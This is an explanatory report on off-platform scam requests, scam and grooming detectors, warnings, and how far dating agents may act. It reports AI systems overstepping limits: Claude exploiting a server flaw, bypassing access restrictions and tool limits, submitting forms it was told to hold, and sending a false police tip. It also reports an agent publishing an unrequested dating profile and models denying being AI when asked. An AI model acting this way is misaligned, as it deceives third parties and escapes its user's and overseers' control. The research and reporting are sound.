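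The 19% probably understates how often honest people ask to move. The researchers' data captured only phone numbers written as ten digits in a row, so it missed numbers with hyphens, Instagram names and requests that the other person turned down. The 19% also covers very short conversations, which the decoy figure leaves out. Half of the dating conversations had eight messages or fewer. If nearly all the phone numbers appeared in the longer half, the rate there would be close to 38%. But the paper doesn't mention removing scammers, so a few of the numbers may be theirs. The conversations also date from 2015, and habits may have changed.

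The timing is similar in the two studies. Scammers gave the decoys a phone number at a median of 24 messages, and the dating app's users exchanged one at 22. The decoys stalled before agreeing to move, which may have delayed the scammers, but there is no evidence here that honest people wait much longer. Dating conversations that included a number lasted a median of 4.5 days in total, so a match who asks for WhatsApp on the third day is behaving normally. Sharing a number in the opening message is unusual, however, as only 1,722 of nearly 2.1 million opening messages contained one, or about one in 1,200.

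### How many matches are scammers

How strongly a request to move off-platform suggests a scam also depends on the base rate, the share of all matches who are scammers. There is no public estimate of that share.

The highest official number comes from the FTC, which alleged in a 2019 lawsuit that as many as 25% to 30% of the people registering on Match.com each day were there to attempt scams. The company replied that the vast majority of these accounts were spam, bots or people with something to sell, not romance scammers, according to MediaPost's *Match.com Duped Subscribers, Exposed Them To Scammers, FTC Alleges*. Match Group, which owns Match.com, settled for $14 million without admitting liability (Courthouse News, *Match Group to pay FTC $14 million*, 2025).

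Even if the FTC was right, it was describing new accounts. Match.com deleted some of those accounts after a fraud review, so scammers' share of matches could be much lower than their share of new accounts. But it could be higher than their share of the remaining accounts, because a scammer may write to far more people than an honest user does.

According to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Reports 660,000 Suspended Accounts in Past Year*, Match Group has since reported removing more than 610,000 accounts for scams and spam in a year. Turning that number into a rate would require knowing the total number of accounts and how many people each scammer reached.

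The rate may also be changing quickly. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) draws on 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit. Among these, scams that draw the target into conversation, including romance and job scams, grew by almost 100% a year from 2020 to 2025. Some of that growth may reflect more people posting, and the first year's data began only in June, which exaggerates the increase.

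### What a request does to the odds

The calculation below uses the scammers' rate of 63.4% from the decoy study. Every other input is an assumption, chosen to show how the answer changes.

If 1% of 10,000 matches are scammers, there are 100 scammers, and about 63 of them ask to move off the platform. If 20% of the 9,900 honest matches also ask, that adds 1,980 requests. Of the 2,043 people who ask, about 63 are scammers, so a request raises the chance that a match is a scammer from 1% to about 3%.

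| Scammers among matches (assumed) | Honest matches who ask to move (assumed) | Chance of a scammer after a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 38% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% |

The result varies enough across the rows to support either side. If half of honest matches ask, the request is almost useless as a sign of a scam. If scammers are common and honest people rarely ask, one request in four comes from a scammer. The last row assumes that honest people ask at a rate well below the 19% that Zhang and Yasseri found, so it seems the least likely on present evidence.

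The same calculation works for a match who doesn't ask to leave the platform. In the first row, 37 of the 100 scammers never ask, and the chance that a match who hasn't asked is a scammer falls from 1% to about 0.5%. An assistant shouldn't treat someone as safe just because he is happy to stay on Tinder.

A 3% chance that a match is a criminal is enough to justify a short warning, which does almost no harm to an honest match. It doesn't justify telling the user that her match is probably a criminal, because that would be wrong about 97 times in 100.

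### When several signs come together

People easily explain away a single warning sign but become suspicious when several appear together, according to earlier research reviewed in *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026). This growing suspicion is reasonable, because each new sign multiplies the odds that someone is a scammer by the share of scammers who show it, divided by the share of honest people who do.

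In the first row, a match who asks to move has a 3% chance of being a scammer. If 60% of scammers and 10% of honest matches refuse every video call, a match who also refuses has sixfold higher odds of being a scammer, which raises the chance to 16%. If 30% of scammers and 1% of honest matches bring up an investment and offer to teach it, a match who does all three has an 85% chance. Nobody has measured the rates for video calls or investment talk, so these results only illustrate how quickly separate signs can add up.

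Some signs deserve more weight than others:

- A refusal to call means little if it happens once, since an honest person may be shy or share a bedroom. It means more if he refuses for weeks and also finds a new obstacle every time she suggests meeting.
- Wanting a private channel is common among honest people. Asking her to hide the relationship from her sister is more worrying, because it isolates her.
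- Talk of investing is probably the strongest sign, even without a request for money. Spokoyny and colleagues note that some scammers never ask for money and instead lead the target to ask whether she can invest too. An assistant that waits for him to ask her for money may therefore wait too long.

A match's attempts to check that the other person is genuine are very weak evidence of good intent, even though they seem reassuring. An honest, cautious match might make such checks, but so did the scammer in most of the conversations, for example by asking if the decoy was a real person. Some scammers also asked whether the decoy had run into other scammers.

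Most of these signs also come late, so on day three the woman's assistant may have nothing to go on except the request itself.

Multiplying the odds also assumes that the signs are independent, and among honest people they often aren't. A gay man whose family would throw him out may leave the dating app early, avoid video and ask for discretion, all for the same reason. Suppose half of the honest people who ask for discretion also refuse video, while the scammers' rate stays at 60%. For someone who has already asked for discretion, refusing video then multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of six. An assistant that counted the man's three signs separately would wrongly conclude that he was dangerous.

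The country matters for the same reason. Amirkhani and colleagues interviewed 24 victims of romance scams in Iran, where the law forbids relationships before marriage and the state bans dating apps. Couples there often meet on social media and keep the relationship secret to protect themselves. Secrecy and private messaging are therefore much weaker evidence of bad intent there than they might be in the United States. An assistant that relied on American warning lists would suspect many honest couples.

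### When the other person is a child

A request to move off-platform should count as stronger evidence of bad intent when an adult stranger makes it to a child. Adults have few innocent reasons to ask a ten-year-old they met in a game for her Snapchat name, so the share of these requests that are innocent is probably far lower than in dating, though no study has measured it.

An AI should refuse to give a stranger a child's details even if the odds of harm are very low. Suppose that only one in 1,000 adults who made such a request meant harm. Refusing them all would protect children from that one adult, and the other 999 would lose nothing they had a right to. Between two adults, refusing gets in the way of a relationship that both may want, so an AI needs much stronger evidence before it obstructs a dating match than before it refuses a stranger access to a child.

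### Job scams, where the move is part of the script

A request to move probably reveals more about intent in a job scam. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) had an AI answer job-scam messages that people had reported or forwarded. It exchanged messages with 1,901 scammers over ten months.

The scams usually follow the same stages. A supposed recruiter offers the target well-paid remote work, asks about their background and then passes them to a "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram. The trainer has them register on a fake work site and complete simple tasks, such as rating products. The site shows their earnings growing, but they have to deposit cryptocurrency before they can withdraw anything. The deposits get larger until the scammer disappears.

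Of 388 conversations that began by text message, 347 (89%) moved to Telegram or WhatsApp. Most went to Telegram, but the scammers may not have preferred it. WhatsApp's rules for business accounts stopped the researchers from writing first, so they often asked for an alternative. The count seems to cover only conversations in which the scammer eventually gave a cryptocurrency address, so the share that moved may be lower among scams that ended sooner.

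Only 10 of the 133 conversations that began on Telegram or WhatsApp moved to another app, because the scammer was already where he wanted to be. If a stranger first makes contact on WhatsApp, the fact that he never asks to move doesn't show that he is safe.

Honest recruiters also change channels, for example to arrange a video interview, but few would send an applicant to an unknown trainer on Telegram with a referral code. Pitumpe and Rahmati didn't study honest recruiters, so the size of the difference is unknown. An assistant should still be far more suspicious of that hand-off than of a dating match who wants to use WhatsApp.

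### What dating companies could publish

Dating companies already hold much of the data needed to settle how strongly a request to move off-platform indicates intent. Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* reports that Face Check reduced interactions with "bad actors" by more than 50% where Tinder introduced it. The company measures exposure to such accounts with a random sample of profile views, according to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real*. It presumably knows what share of those views involved a bad actor before and after Face Check was introduced. If it published those figures, outsiders would have a starting point for estimating the base rate of bad actors.

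A fuller study would take a random sample of matches and record who first suggested leaving the platform, after how many messages, and which channel they proposed. Six months later, the company would check which of those people were scammers. The study would need separate results for different countries, ages and sexual orientations, because honest people's habits differ between these groups. The company could publish the totals without releasing anyone's messages.

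The hardest part of measuring how well a request to move predicts fraud would be deciding who was honest. If moderators ban people partly for asking to leave, the request will look like a better sign of fraud than it is. Many scammers would also be counted as honest, because the fraud happens after the conversation has moved and the victim may never tell the dating app. Comparing the company's records with complaints to the FBI and FTC would identify some of them. Match Group also receives some such reports directly, and its figures include about 11,500 accounts removed for off-platform misconduct.

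Until a company publishes such a study, an assistant can tell its user which signs are worrying and why, but it would have to make up a figure such as a 3% chance that her match is a scammer.

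## Whether detection and warnings work before the move

The scammers who wrote to Spokoyny and colleagues' decoys first mentioned another platform after a median of 11 messages. Software meant to protect a woman before she leaves a dating app therefore has about ten messages to analyze, most of them small talk. Keeping her on the app gives the software more time, but that only helps if the software eventually detects signs of a scam. An assistant can also warn everyone on day three without detecting anything, but the warning has to persuade people who may have seen it many times.

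### Why friendly messages get past filters

Many moderation filters score each message separately. This works for a threat or a demand for gift cards, because the harmful part is in the message itself. Romance-baiting produces few such messages. "How was your shift?" looks the same from a boyfriend and from a scammer. The pattern appears only over weeks, as the scammer becomes close very quickly, mentions his wealth and then starts talking about investments, so these filters can't detect it.

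In 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included only the hook and line stages of the scam. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged even one message in it.

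| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue was a false alarm. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate for romance-baiting at zero. Llama Guard 3 can evidently recognise fraud when the wording makes it obvious. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language, so they also missed the tax scams.

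OpenAI's filter flagged far more romance-baiting dialogues than ordinary chats, but that difference is hard to use. In a dialogue of 210 to 350 turns, the filter has many chances to flag a harmless message by mistake, and a moderator who opened the case would find only a joke.

Other detectors also have trouble with scams that depend on conversation. *Scam Shield* (2025) describes a system of several models that vote, which caught 73% of romance scams. It caught a larger share of other types, because romance scam messages contain fewer clear references to money. Lu, Butler and colleagues found that ready-made detectors did worst on scams that try to get a reply. The language models they tested had false-positive rates of up to 60.2% and false-negative rates of up to 18.8%.

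### Scoring the whole conversation

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation. A language model writes the summary after the first three messages, including who the other person claims to be and how threatening the exchange looks. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat looks high. Another step uses the summary and the latest messages to judge whether the conversation is heading towards a scam, so a claim made on the first evening can still affect the judgement a month later.

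The detector was tested on 83 real romance frauds that a researcher recorded between 2021 and 2025 by chatting with the fraudsters. Half of these conversations lasted at least 469 turns. Scoring messages one at a time caught 7.1% of the frauds, on average at about turn 313. Reading the last six messages together caught 48.2%. The detector with a running summary caught all 83, half of them by turn 6.

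That would be early enough to warn many users before the scammer mentions WhatsApp, but the timing depends on the underlying model. With a smaller model, the detector still caught 98.8% of the frauds, but its first alarm came at turn 15 on average instead of turn 9.

Testing a detector only on scams can't show how often it flags harmless conversations. A detector that flagged every conversation at the sixth message would also have caught all 83 scams. Adnan and colleagues therefore assembled a second set, with 128 scams of eight types and 150 harmless conversations. The detector caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged four of the harmless conversations (2.7%). They then wrote 76 harmless conversations that open the way scams do, for example with a text to a wrong number or a message from a recruiter. The detector flagged five of these (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number chats.

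If 1% of dating matches are scammers, only about one in eight alarms from a detector with that 6.6% error rate would be correct, even if it caught nearly every scammer. That share could be even lower on a dating app, because none of the harmless test conversations came from dating apps. Honest people there flirt, grow close quickly and suggest moving to WhatsApp, and the detector treats a switch to another channel as a warning sign.

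The fraudsters in the 83 recorded chats also posed as military officers, oil workers and celebrities. These personas are notorious in romance fraud, so a language model may recognise them within a few lines. A romance-baiter who claims a more ordinary job could be harder to spot. One of the two scams the detector missed in the second set was a romance-baiting conversation that read like a chat between ordinary acquaintances and never got as far as an investment or a link.

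Recognising a scam is also different from predicting when the scammer will demand money or information. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on 11,573 scam conversations reconstructed from reports the public sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. At each turn, a model estimated how close the scammer was to making the demand. The score was how often the model rated a turn close to the demand as riskier than an earlier turn, so guessing would score 50%.

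A program that knew only how many turns had passed scored 77.6%. A small language model trained for the task scored 83.4%, but four general models without that training scored 63.3% to 69.9%, worse than counting turns. With false alarms held at 10%, every method gave only about one or two turns' notice of the demand. The general models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, an assistant would be unwise to wait for signs that the demand is near before it says anything.

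### Asking the match if he is an AI

A user can try to find out whether she is talking to an AI by asking. Gressel and colleagues tested three models in use in 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7), giving each the instructions from their seven-day trust trial, which told the AI to pose as a human. They then gave each model five prompts, 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" and a plea that it is unethical to use AI to deceive people. The models never said they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

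Companies have since replaced all three models, so the result doesn't show how current ones behave. Anyone with access to Claude could repeat the five questions to check whether it follows Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI. But even if Claude always did, a user would learn almost nothing from a match who denies being an AI, because a scammer can run a downloaded model that follows no such rule, and a human scammer can truthfully say that he is human. An admission would still be important information.

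### Detecting grooming early

Research on detecting grooming goes back further. In 2012, a competition called PAN asked entrants to find sexual predators in a large collection of chats and pick out the messages most typical of predators. The predatory chats came from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. The organisers mixed these with far more harmless chats and some sexual conversations between adults. Most entrants first looked for suspicious conversations and then worked out which participant was the predator, according to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020).

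*Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) reports that researchers have scored 87% at detecting grooming in the PAN chats, on a measure that combines the share of grooming found with the share of flags that were correct. Most of this research analysed finished conversations, which may help the police but comes too late to protect the child.

Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, made the test more realistic by having software analyze each chat as it arrives and raise an alarm if it detects grooming. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, used the same data, with 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones, to compare this approach with a new one. The best version of the older method flagged every grooming chat, but only 4.7% of its alarms were correct.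 The new method caught 98.3% of the grooming chats, and 47.5% of its alarms were correct.

This strict count treated an alarm in a grooming chat as wrong if it came at an innocent message. If timing doesn't matter, 21.5% of the older method's alarms and 54.8% of the new one's were correct. At 54.8%, the new method would wrongly flag about one ordinary chat in 210. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day. If their chats averaged 36 messages, as the ordinary chats in the test did, the same error rate would produce about 800,000 false alarms daily. To reduce that number, Roblox would have to set a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more groomers.

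Both methods raised the alarm within the first 20% of the conversation on average. The grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages, so the alarm could still come several hundred messages in. The study doesn't compare the timing of the alarms with when the adult asked to move to another channel, so the child may already have left the platform before the alarm.

The ordinary chats were also short because the dataset splits conversations into segments. A real friendship between two children can run to thousands of messages, so the software has far more chances to raise a false alarm than it does in 36 messages. The false alarm rate for long friendships could therefore be higher than in the test.

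Roblox, which has many child users, runs a detection system called Sentinel. According to the company's announcement (Roblox, 2025), Sentinel compares each message with two collections. One contains chats from users with a long clean record, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found child endangerment. "Where are you from?" resembles the second collection, but one such question isn't enough to trigger a review. Sentinel checks whether a few risky messages stand out among a user's many harmless ones, because averaging all the messages would hide the risky ones. Human analysts then investigate the accounts it flags.

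In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox make about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Sentinel accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected. According to S&P Global, Roblox has since said its algorithms flag 75% of what it reports to NCMEC before any user complains, but that figure covers more than Sentinel. The Sentinel announcement gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of messages the system typically needs before it flags someone. The 1,200 reports show Sentinel finds suspected abuse, but not what share of the abuse it finds.

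### How test conversations differ from real ones

A volunteer posing as a child wants the groomer to keep talking so that she can collect evidence. A real child might change the subject, stop replying for a week or tell a friend. Software trained on the volunteers' chats may partly learn how adults imitate children. The researcher who studied the 83 romance frauds had a similar reason to keep talking, and knew from the start that the men were lying.

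AI-written scams have the opposite problem of being too complete. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to include typical romance-baiting tactics and kept only dialogues that passed review. Real scams are messier, so the invented dialogues were probably easier to recognise. That makes the filters' failure more striking, and it makes it less impressive that Adnan and colleagues' detector caught all 18 AI-written scams in their collection.

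Victims' reports describe real events, but victims write them after discovering the fraud. By then they know which moments mattered, and they leave out most of the small talk that a detector would have to read. Sun and colleagues also used language models to turn these reports into ordered conversations. A better test would use complete dating-app conversations, including those of honest couples who moved to WhatsApp and are still together.

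### Whether people act on warnings

Warnings can change what people do, at least in web browsers. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, so the kind of warning and its design evidently matter a great deal. People may also ignore warnings about a relationship more often, because it is easier to give up an unfamiliar website than a man who has written every evening for three weeks.

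The dating app Tinder said in 2021 that its "Are You Sure?" prompt, which asks people to reconsider a message likely to offend, had reduced inappropriate language by more than 10% in early tests. That prompt works on the sender, who may have been careless. Scammers deceive people deliberately, so a scam warning has to work on the person receiving the message.

These figures measure what people did on a screen, which may not show whether a scam later harmed them. A woman might read a warning and stay on Tinder for another week, then lose her savings in the third month. She might also ignore the advice about WhatsApp but remember the part about investments and keep her money. Counts of removed accounts are even less direct measures of harm. WhatsApp said it had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many users its warnings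 protected. A count of scam alerts in Google Messages would have the same limitation.

Banks can get closer to measuring whether warnings work, because they know whether a customer went ahead with a payment after seeing one. But cancelling a payment doesn't always save the money, since a scammer who is still talking to the customer can persuade her to try another bank.

Users' reports about a tool are even weaker evidence. After trying Adnan and colleagues' detector, users reported more trust and more confidence in themselves. The study had no comparison group for this change, and confidence could be harmful if it leads someone to rely on a detector that has missed the scam.

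Children told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that they wanted warnings but might not read them. For Ofcom's *Consulting children on proposed safety measures against online grooming*, researchers held workshops with 77 children aged 13 to 17 in English and Welsh schools in spring 2024. The researchers described safety messages that would appear when a child turned off a protective setting, answered a connection request, received a first message from a stranger, or blocked or reported someone, but none was triggered by a request to move to another app.

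At first, 90% of the children agreed with the idea. After discussing it, 87% still did, but the share who strongly agreed had fallen from 43% to 30%. A 16-year-old girl said she scrolls to the end of terms and conditions and accepts them without reading. Others expected to get tired of repeated messages. They suggested short text or a video, a limit on how often a message appears, and a delay of about five seconds before anyone can dismiss it. Several wanted to hear what could happen, not just what to avoid. A 14-year-old boy said an order would annoy him, but an explanation would make him feel "more supported".

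The children were giving opinions about messages they had not yet received. Ofcom's researchers acknowledge that a workshop about grooming may have made the children take the subject more seriously than they would at home. A girl who approves of a five-second delay in a classroom might put her phone down when one appears in the evening.

### A warning that names the next step

Suppose a woman's match asks for her WhatsApp number on the third day, and her assistant can show her one of two warnings.

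- The general warning says: "Be careful. Scammers often ask people to move to another app."
- The specific warning says: "Most people who ask this are genuine. But if he later offers to show you how to invest, or has an emergency and needs money, stop and talk to your sister before you pay anything."

With the general warning, she has to judge him now, when she has almost nothing to go on. He has been kind, she likes him, and honest matches ask for her number too. She will probably decide that the warning doesn't apply to him, and it gives her no reason to reconsider in week five.

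With the specific warning, she can go on liking him and still know what should make her more suspicious. If he brings up investing a month later, she may remember that her assistant predicted it. An offer to teach her to invest would also be much stronger evidence than the request was. At the same invented rates as before (30% of scammers and 1% of honest matches make such an offer), it would raise the chance that he is a scammer from 3% to about 48%.

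A specific warning can also be about the wrong step. Sun and colleagues asked five language models to predict what a scammer would do next, starting from the point where the conversation already looked like a scam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, predicting 79.4% of the scammer's later actions when it could make as many predictions as it liked and 63.9% when it had to make exactly as many as there were actions. On day three the assistant knows less than these models did, so it should name two or three common steps and say that there are others. If it warns only about investing, the woman may feel safe when her match asks for help with a customs fee instead.

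A scammer could prepare her for this warning too, by joking that dating apps think anyone with savings is a crook. But he would have to bring up money early, which is itself suspicious. So the specific warning seems better, and it fits what the children told Ofcom they wanted, though only an experiment can show whether it saves anyone money.

### What only the companies can measure

Published tests show that software can recognise many scams from how a conversation unfolds, sometimes within ten messages. Testing whether this recognition prevents losses would take far more people than researchers can usually recruit, because serious harm is rare. If three in 1,000 users who receive a request to move off-platform later lose money, and a better warning cuts that to two, a trial would need about 39,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

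A large dating company could run that trial by showing the general warning to half of the users whose match asks to move and the specific warning to the other half. The company would need to find out who lost money months later, either by asking users directly or by matching its records with those of banks and fraud agencies under strict privacy rules. The number of users who stay on the app would be a poor measure of success, because most of those who leave are talking to honest people.

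Child protection has the same gap between the first conversation and the later harm. In sadistic online exploitation, offenders coerce children into harming themselves or others. NCMEC observed that the public reports more of these cases on Roblox than the company does. Responding in a letter to a US senator, Roblox (2026) said that if such a case appeared on its service only as a suggestion to move elsewhere, the company probably couldn't report it to NCMEC, even though the suggestion breaks its rules. NCMEC had given Roblox only the number of public reports, without the account names it would need to investigate them. Roblox may therefore have a record of the invitation while NCMEC has the complaint about what followed, and neither can connect the two.

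## How far an agent may go in contacting people for its user

A warning leaves the next step to the user, but an agent can take that step itself by writing to her match, sending him her number or booking a table for two. He is then dealing with software he didn't choose and may not know about. Any limit on the agent therefore has to protect both people, although only the user gives it instructions.

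### What these products do now

The large dating apps mostly use AI to advise users. Hinge suggests conversation starters, and the user decides whether to send one. Edge, a new premium tier on Grindr, evaluates how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates. Grindr's chief executive compares it to a concierge, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026).

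Some newer services make the introduction themselves. Known, which interviews its users by voice, invited some of them to a party and gave them envelopes naming the person its AI had picked for them, as a photograph in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) shows. Pairing people at a party means nobody has to hand over a phone number first. Overtone, from Hinge's founder Justin McLeod, promises to do away with the usual habits of dating apps, though SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) called the plan vague.

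Many people ask a general chatbot to help them write to their dating matches. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) compares the chatbots to the hero of Edmond Rostand's play, who writes love letters for a handsomer but less eloquent man. People often call it "chatfishing" when the match doesn't know about the help.

Personal agents can go much further because they have access to the user's accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, can manage calendars, read files, write emails and send WhatsApp messages. The same program can therefore see which evenings its user is free, find her address in an old email and write to a stranger.

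### A dating profile nobody asked for

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up the AI agent OpenClaw to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates, according to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

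Luo was looking for love, but he hadn't asked the agent to look on his behalf. The dating profile the agent published promised that he would take a date on a midnight ride to watch the city lights. Luo said the profile didn't show who he really was. The agent had arguably followed his instructions, because "other platforms" can include a dating site. If it had asked him before publishing the profile, he could have stopped it or corrected the text.

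June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no AI agent, but AFP found her photos on a MoltMatch profile under the name "June Wu". The profile had nine matches and was the site's third "most wanted". Chong doesn't use dating apps and wants the profile removed. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks a person probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures.

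Chun also said that MoltMatch lets agents only swipe, match, message and tip. Those limits didn't help Chong, because the agent joined under a false identity and could do harm with the permitted actions. A site that admits agents also needs to check that each one represents a real person who has agreed to take part.

### Why some would let the agent arrange everything

People who favour full delegation point out that most users want to meet someone, and that swiping and fixing a time are chores. If an agent can do these overnight, both people can spend their time on the date. Friends and professional matchmakers have long made introductions, and few people think less of couples who met that way. An agent could help most with people who write poorly in the local language or are too anxious to reply. It could also get people to meet sooner, which would expose many romance-baiters.

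On this view, frequent requests for approval defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A busy woman uses one so that she doesn't have to deal with every message. If she has told it that it may give her number to promising matches, she may reasonably be annoyed when it asks again.

Most users seem to want less than this. Patrick Kump, an analyst at the research firm M Science, told Marketplace that young users want technology to help them reach an in-person meeting "rather than taking over the whole process". Begeek's *L’IA transforme le dating, mais ne séduit pas tout le monde* (2026) reports a similar result from Match Group's survey of American singles, who accept AI help on the app but don't want it to run the relationship. Match Group sells that kind of help, so it benefits from this finding, and opinions may change as people get used to agents.

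Agents also depend on what people write about themselves. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, told Marketplace about a Hinge date whose profile listed a job he didn't have. He said he had taken ketamine earlier, and she began to feel unsafe. An agent choosing dates by profile would have read the same false information. If it had also handled all the conversation, she would have had no exchange of her own to judge him by.

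### Why others want consent each time

The opposing view is that an agent should get a person's consent each time it reveals their number, location or free evenings. A woman who gives one match her number hasn't agreed to give it to the next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the underlying idea contextual integrity. People share information with the expectations of a particular setting, and moving it to another can wrong them even if it was never secret. For example, a woman's colleagues may know that she works late on Tuesdays, but a stranger could use that information to work out when her flat is empty.

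A phone number is hard to take back. A user can block a match who has her number, but the match can still pass it on or use it to look for her elsewhere. A poor opening line does much less damage, so it makes sense for an agent to ask for approval before sharing her number and be more relaxed about opening lines.

The match has the same interests at stake. If he tells the user about his divorce, he expects her to read it, but he may not expect her assistant to store it or use it when writing to someone else. Joining a dating app to meet people doesn't show that he agrees to either.

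People who hold this view also want the agent to tell the match that an AI is writing. In Rostand's play, Roxane thinks she is falling in love with Christian, but she is falling for Cyrano's words. A match who writes to an undisclosed agent for two weeks could make the same mistake. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' trial trusted an AI partner more than a human one, so the agent may win its user more trust than she could have won herself. If both people use agents, they may meet at the café without having written to each other at all.

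Some matches will leave when they learn that an AI agent is involved. Haworth described herself to Marketplace as "a big AI hater", and she probably wouldn't enjoy a message from somebody's assistant. But if a match would leave on learning about the agent, the user is keeping that person's attention only by hiding it.

Requiring a notice for every kind of help would be excessive. A spelling correction changes nothing that matters to the match. If an AI suggests a joke, and the woman rewrites it and sends it herself, she has still chosen what to say. The match has a much better claim to know when the agent writes and sends messages she hasn't read, because then he isn't talking to her.

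The two views can be reconciled for most of the work. An agent can search, compare diaries and draft messages with little supervision, as long as somebody approves any step that contacts another person or can't be undone.

| Step | Who should agree first |
|---|---|
| Suggest a match, or draft a message for the user to edit | Nobody |
| Create a dating profile | The user, after seeing it |
| Write to someone new | The user, after seeing the text |
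| Send the user's number or change channel | The user, for each recipient |
| Offer times for a meeting | The user, who can choose some in advance |
| Send the user's home address or live location | The user, in a separate request |
| Give the match's number or messages to someone else | The match |

### What developers' rules say about the other person

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, "principals" are the people whose instructions Claude acts on. When Claude contacts a woman's match for her, the match is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to follow his instructions or represent his interests. It should still care about his wellbeing and be honest with him. Similarly, the constitution says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without bargaining for it. It also says Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's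 behalf.

Under those rules, Claude could decline to tell the match whether the woman is seeing anyone else, but it couldn't falsely tell him that she isn't. It also couldn't deny being an AI if he sincerely asked.

OpenAI's Model Spec starts from what the user intends, but the 2025 version also gave the match some protection by telling models to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, limit side effects and protect other people's private information. By that standard, an agent in a case like Luo's should have checked whether a dating profile was within its scope.

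These principles leave many decisions to the company that builds a dating agent, such as whether to tell a match about the AI in the first message or only if the match asks. The company also has to prepare for cases where the model doesn't follow the rules.

### When Claude sent forms it shouldn't have sent

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases in which Claude acted on real websites without authority during tests and internal use: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the US government agencies involved.

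One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank.

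The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Eleven weeks is a long time for the recipient of a false message to go uninformed. If an agent sent someone's address to a match by mistake, both the match and the person who lives there would need to know within minutes.

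The tip resembles Luo's dating profile because in both cases an AI given a loosely defined task presented something false to other people. In another of Anthropic's cases, which is more direct evidence about instructions, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop before submission. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task.

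If a match stops answering on Tinder, a dating agent might find his Instagram account and write to him there because its task is to arrange a date. The user may never have wanted that, and the match would have good reason to feel pursued.

Anthropic's cases show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models, and larger ones may follow instructions better. A company might still choose a small, cheap model for an agent that reads messages all day.

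Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This second measure doesn't depend on Claude's cooperation, because a model that can't reach a website can't submit a form there.

### Controls the model cannot skip

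The decoy system built by Spokoyny and colleagues shows how an approval step can work. A language model wrote the replies to scammers, but a separate, simple program searched the conversation for phone numbers and requests for photos. When it found one, it held the reply in a queue until a staff member approved the next step. Staff also had to review a conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer, even if nothing had triggered the program.

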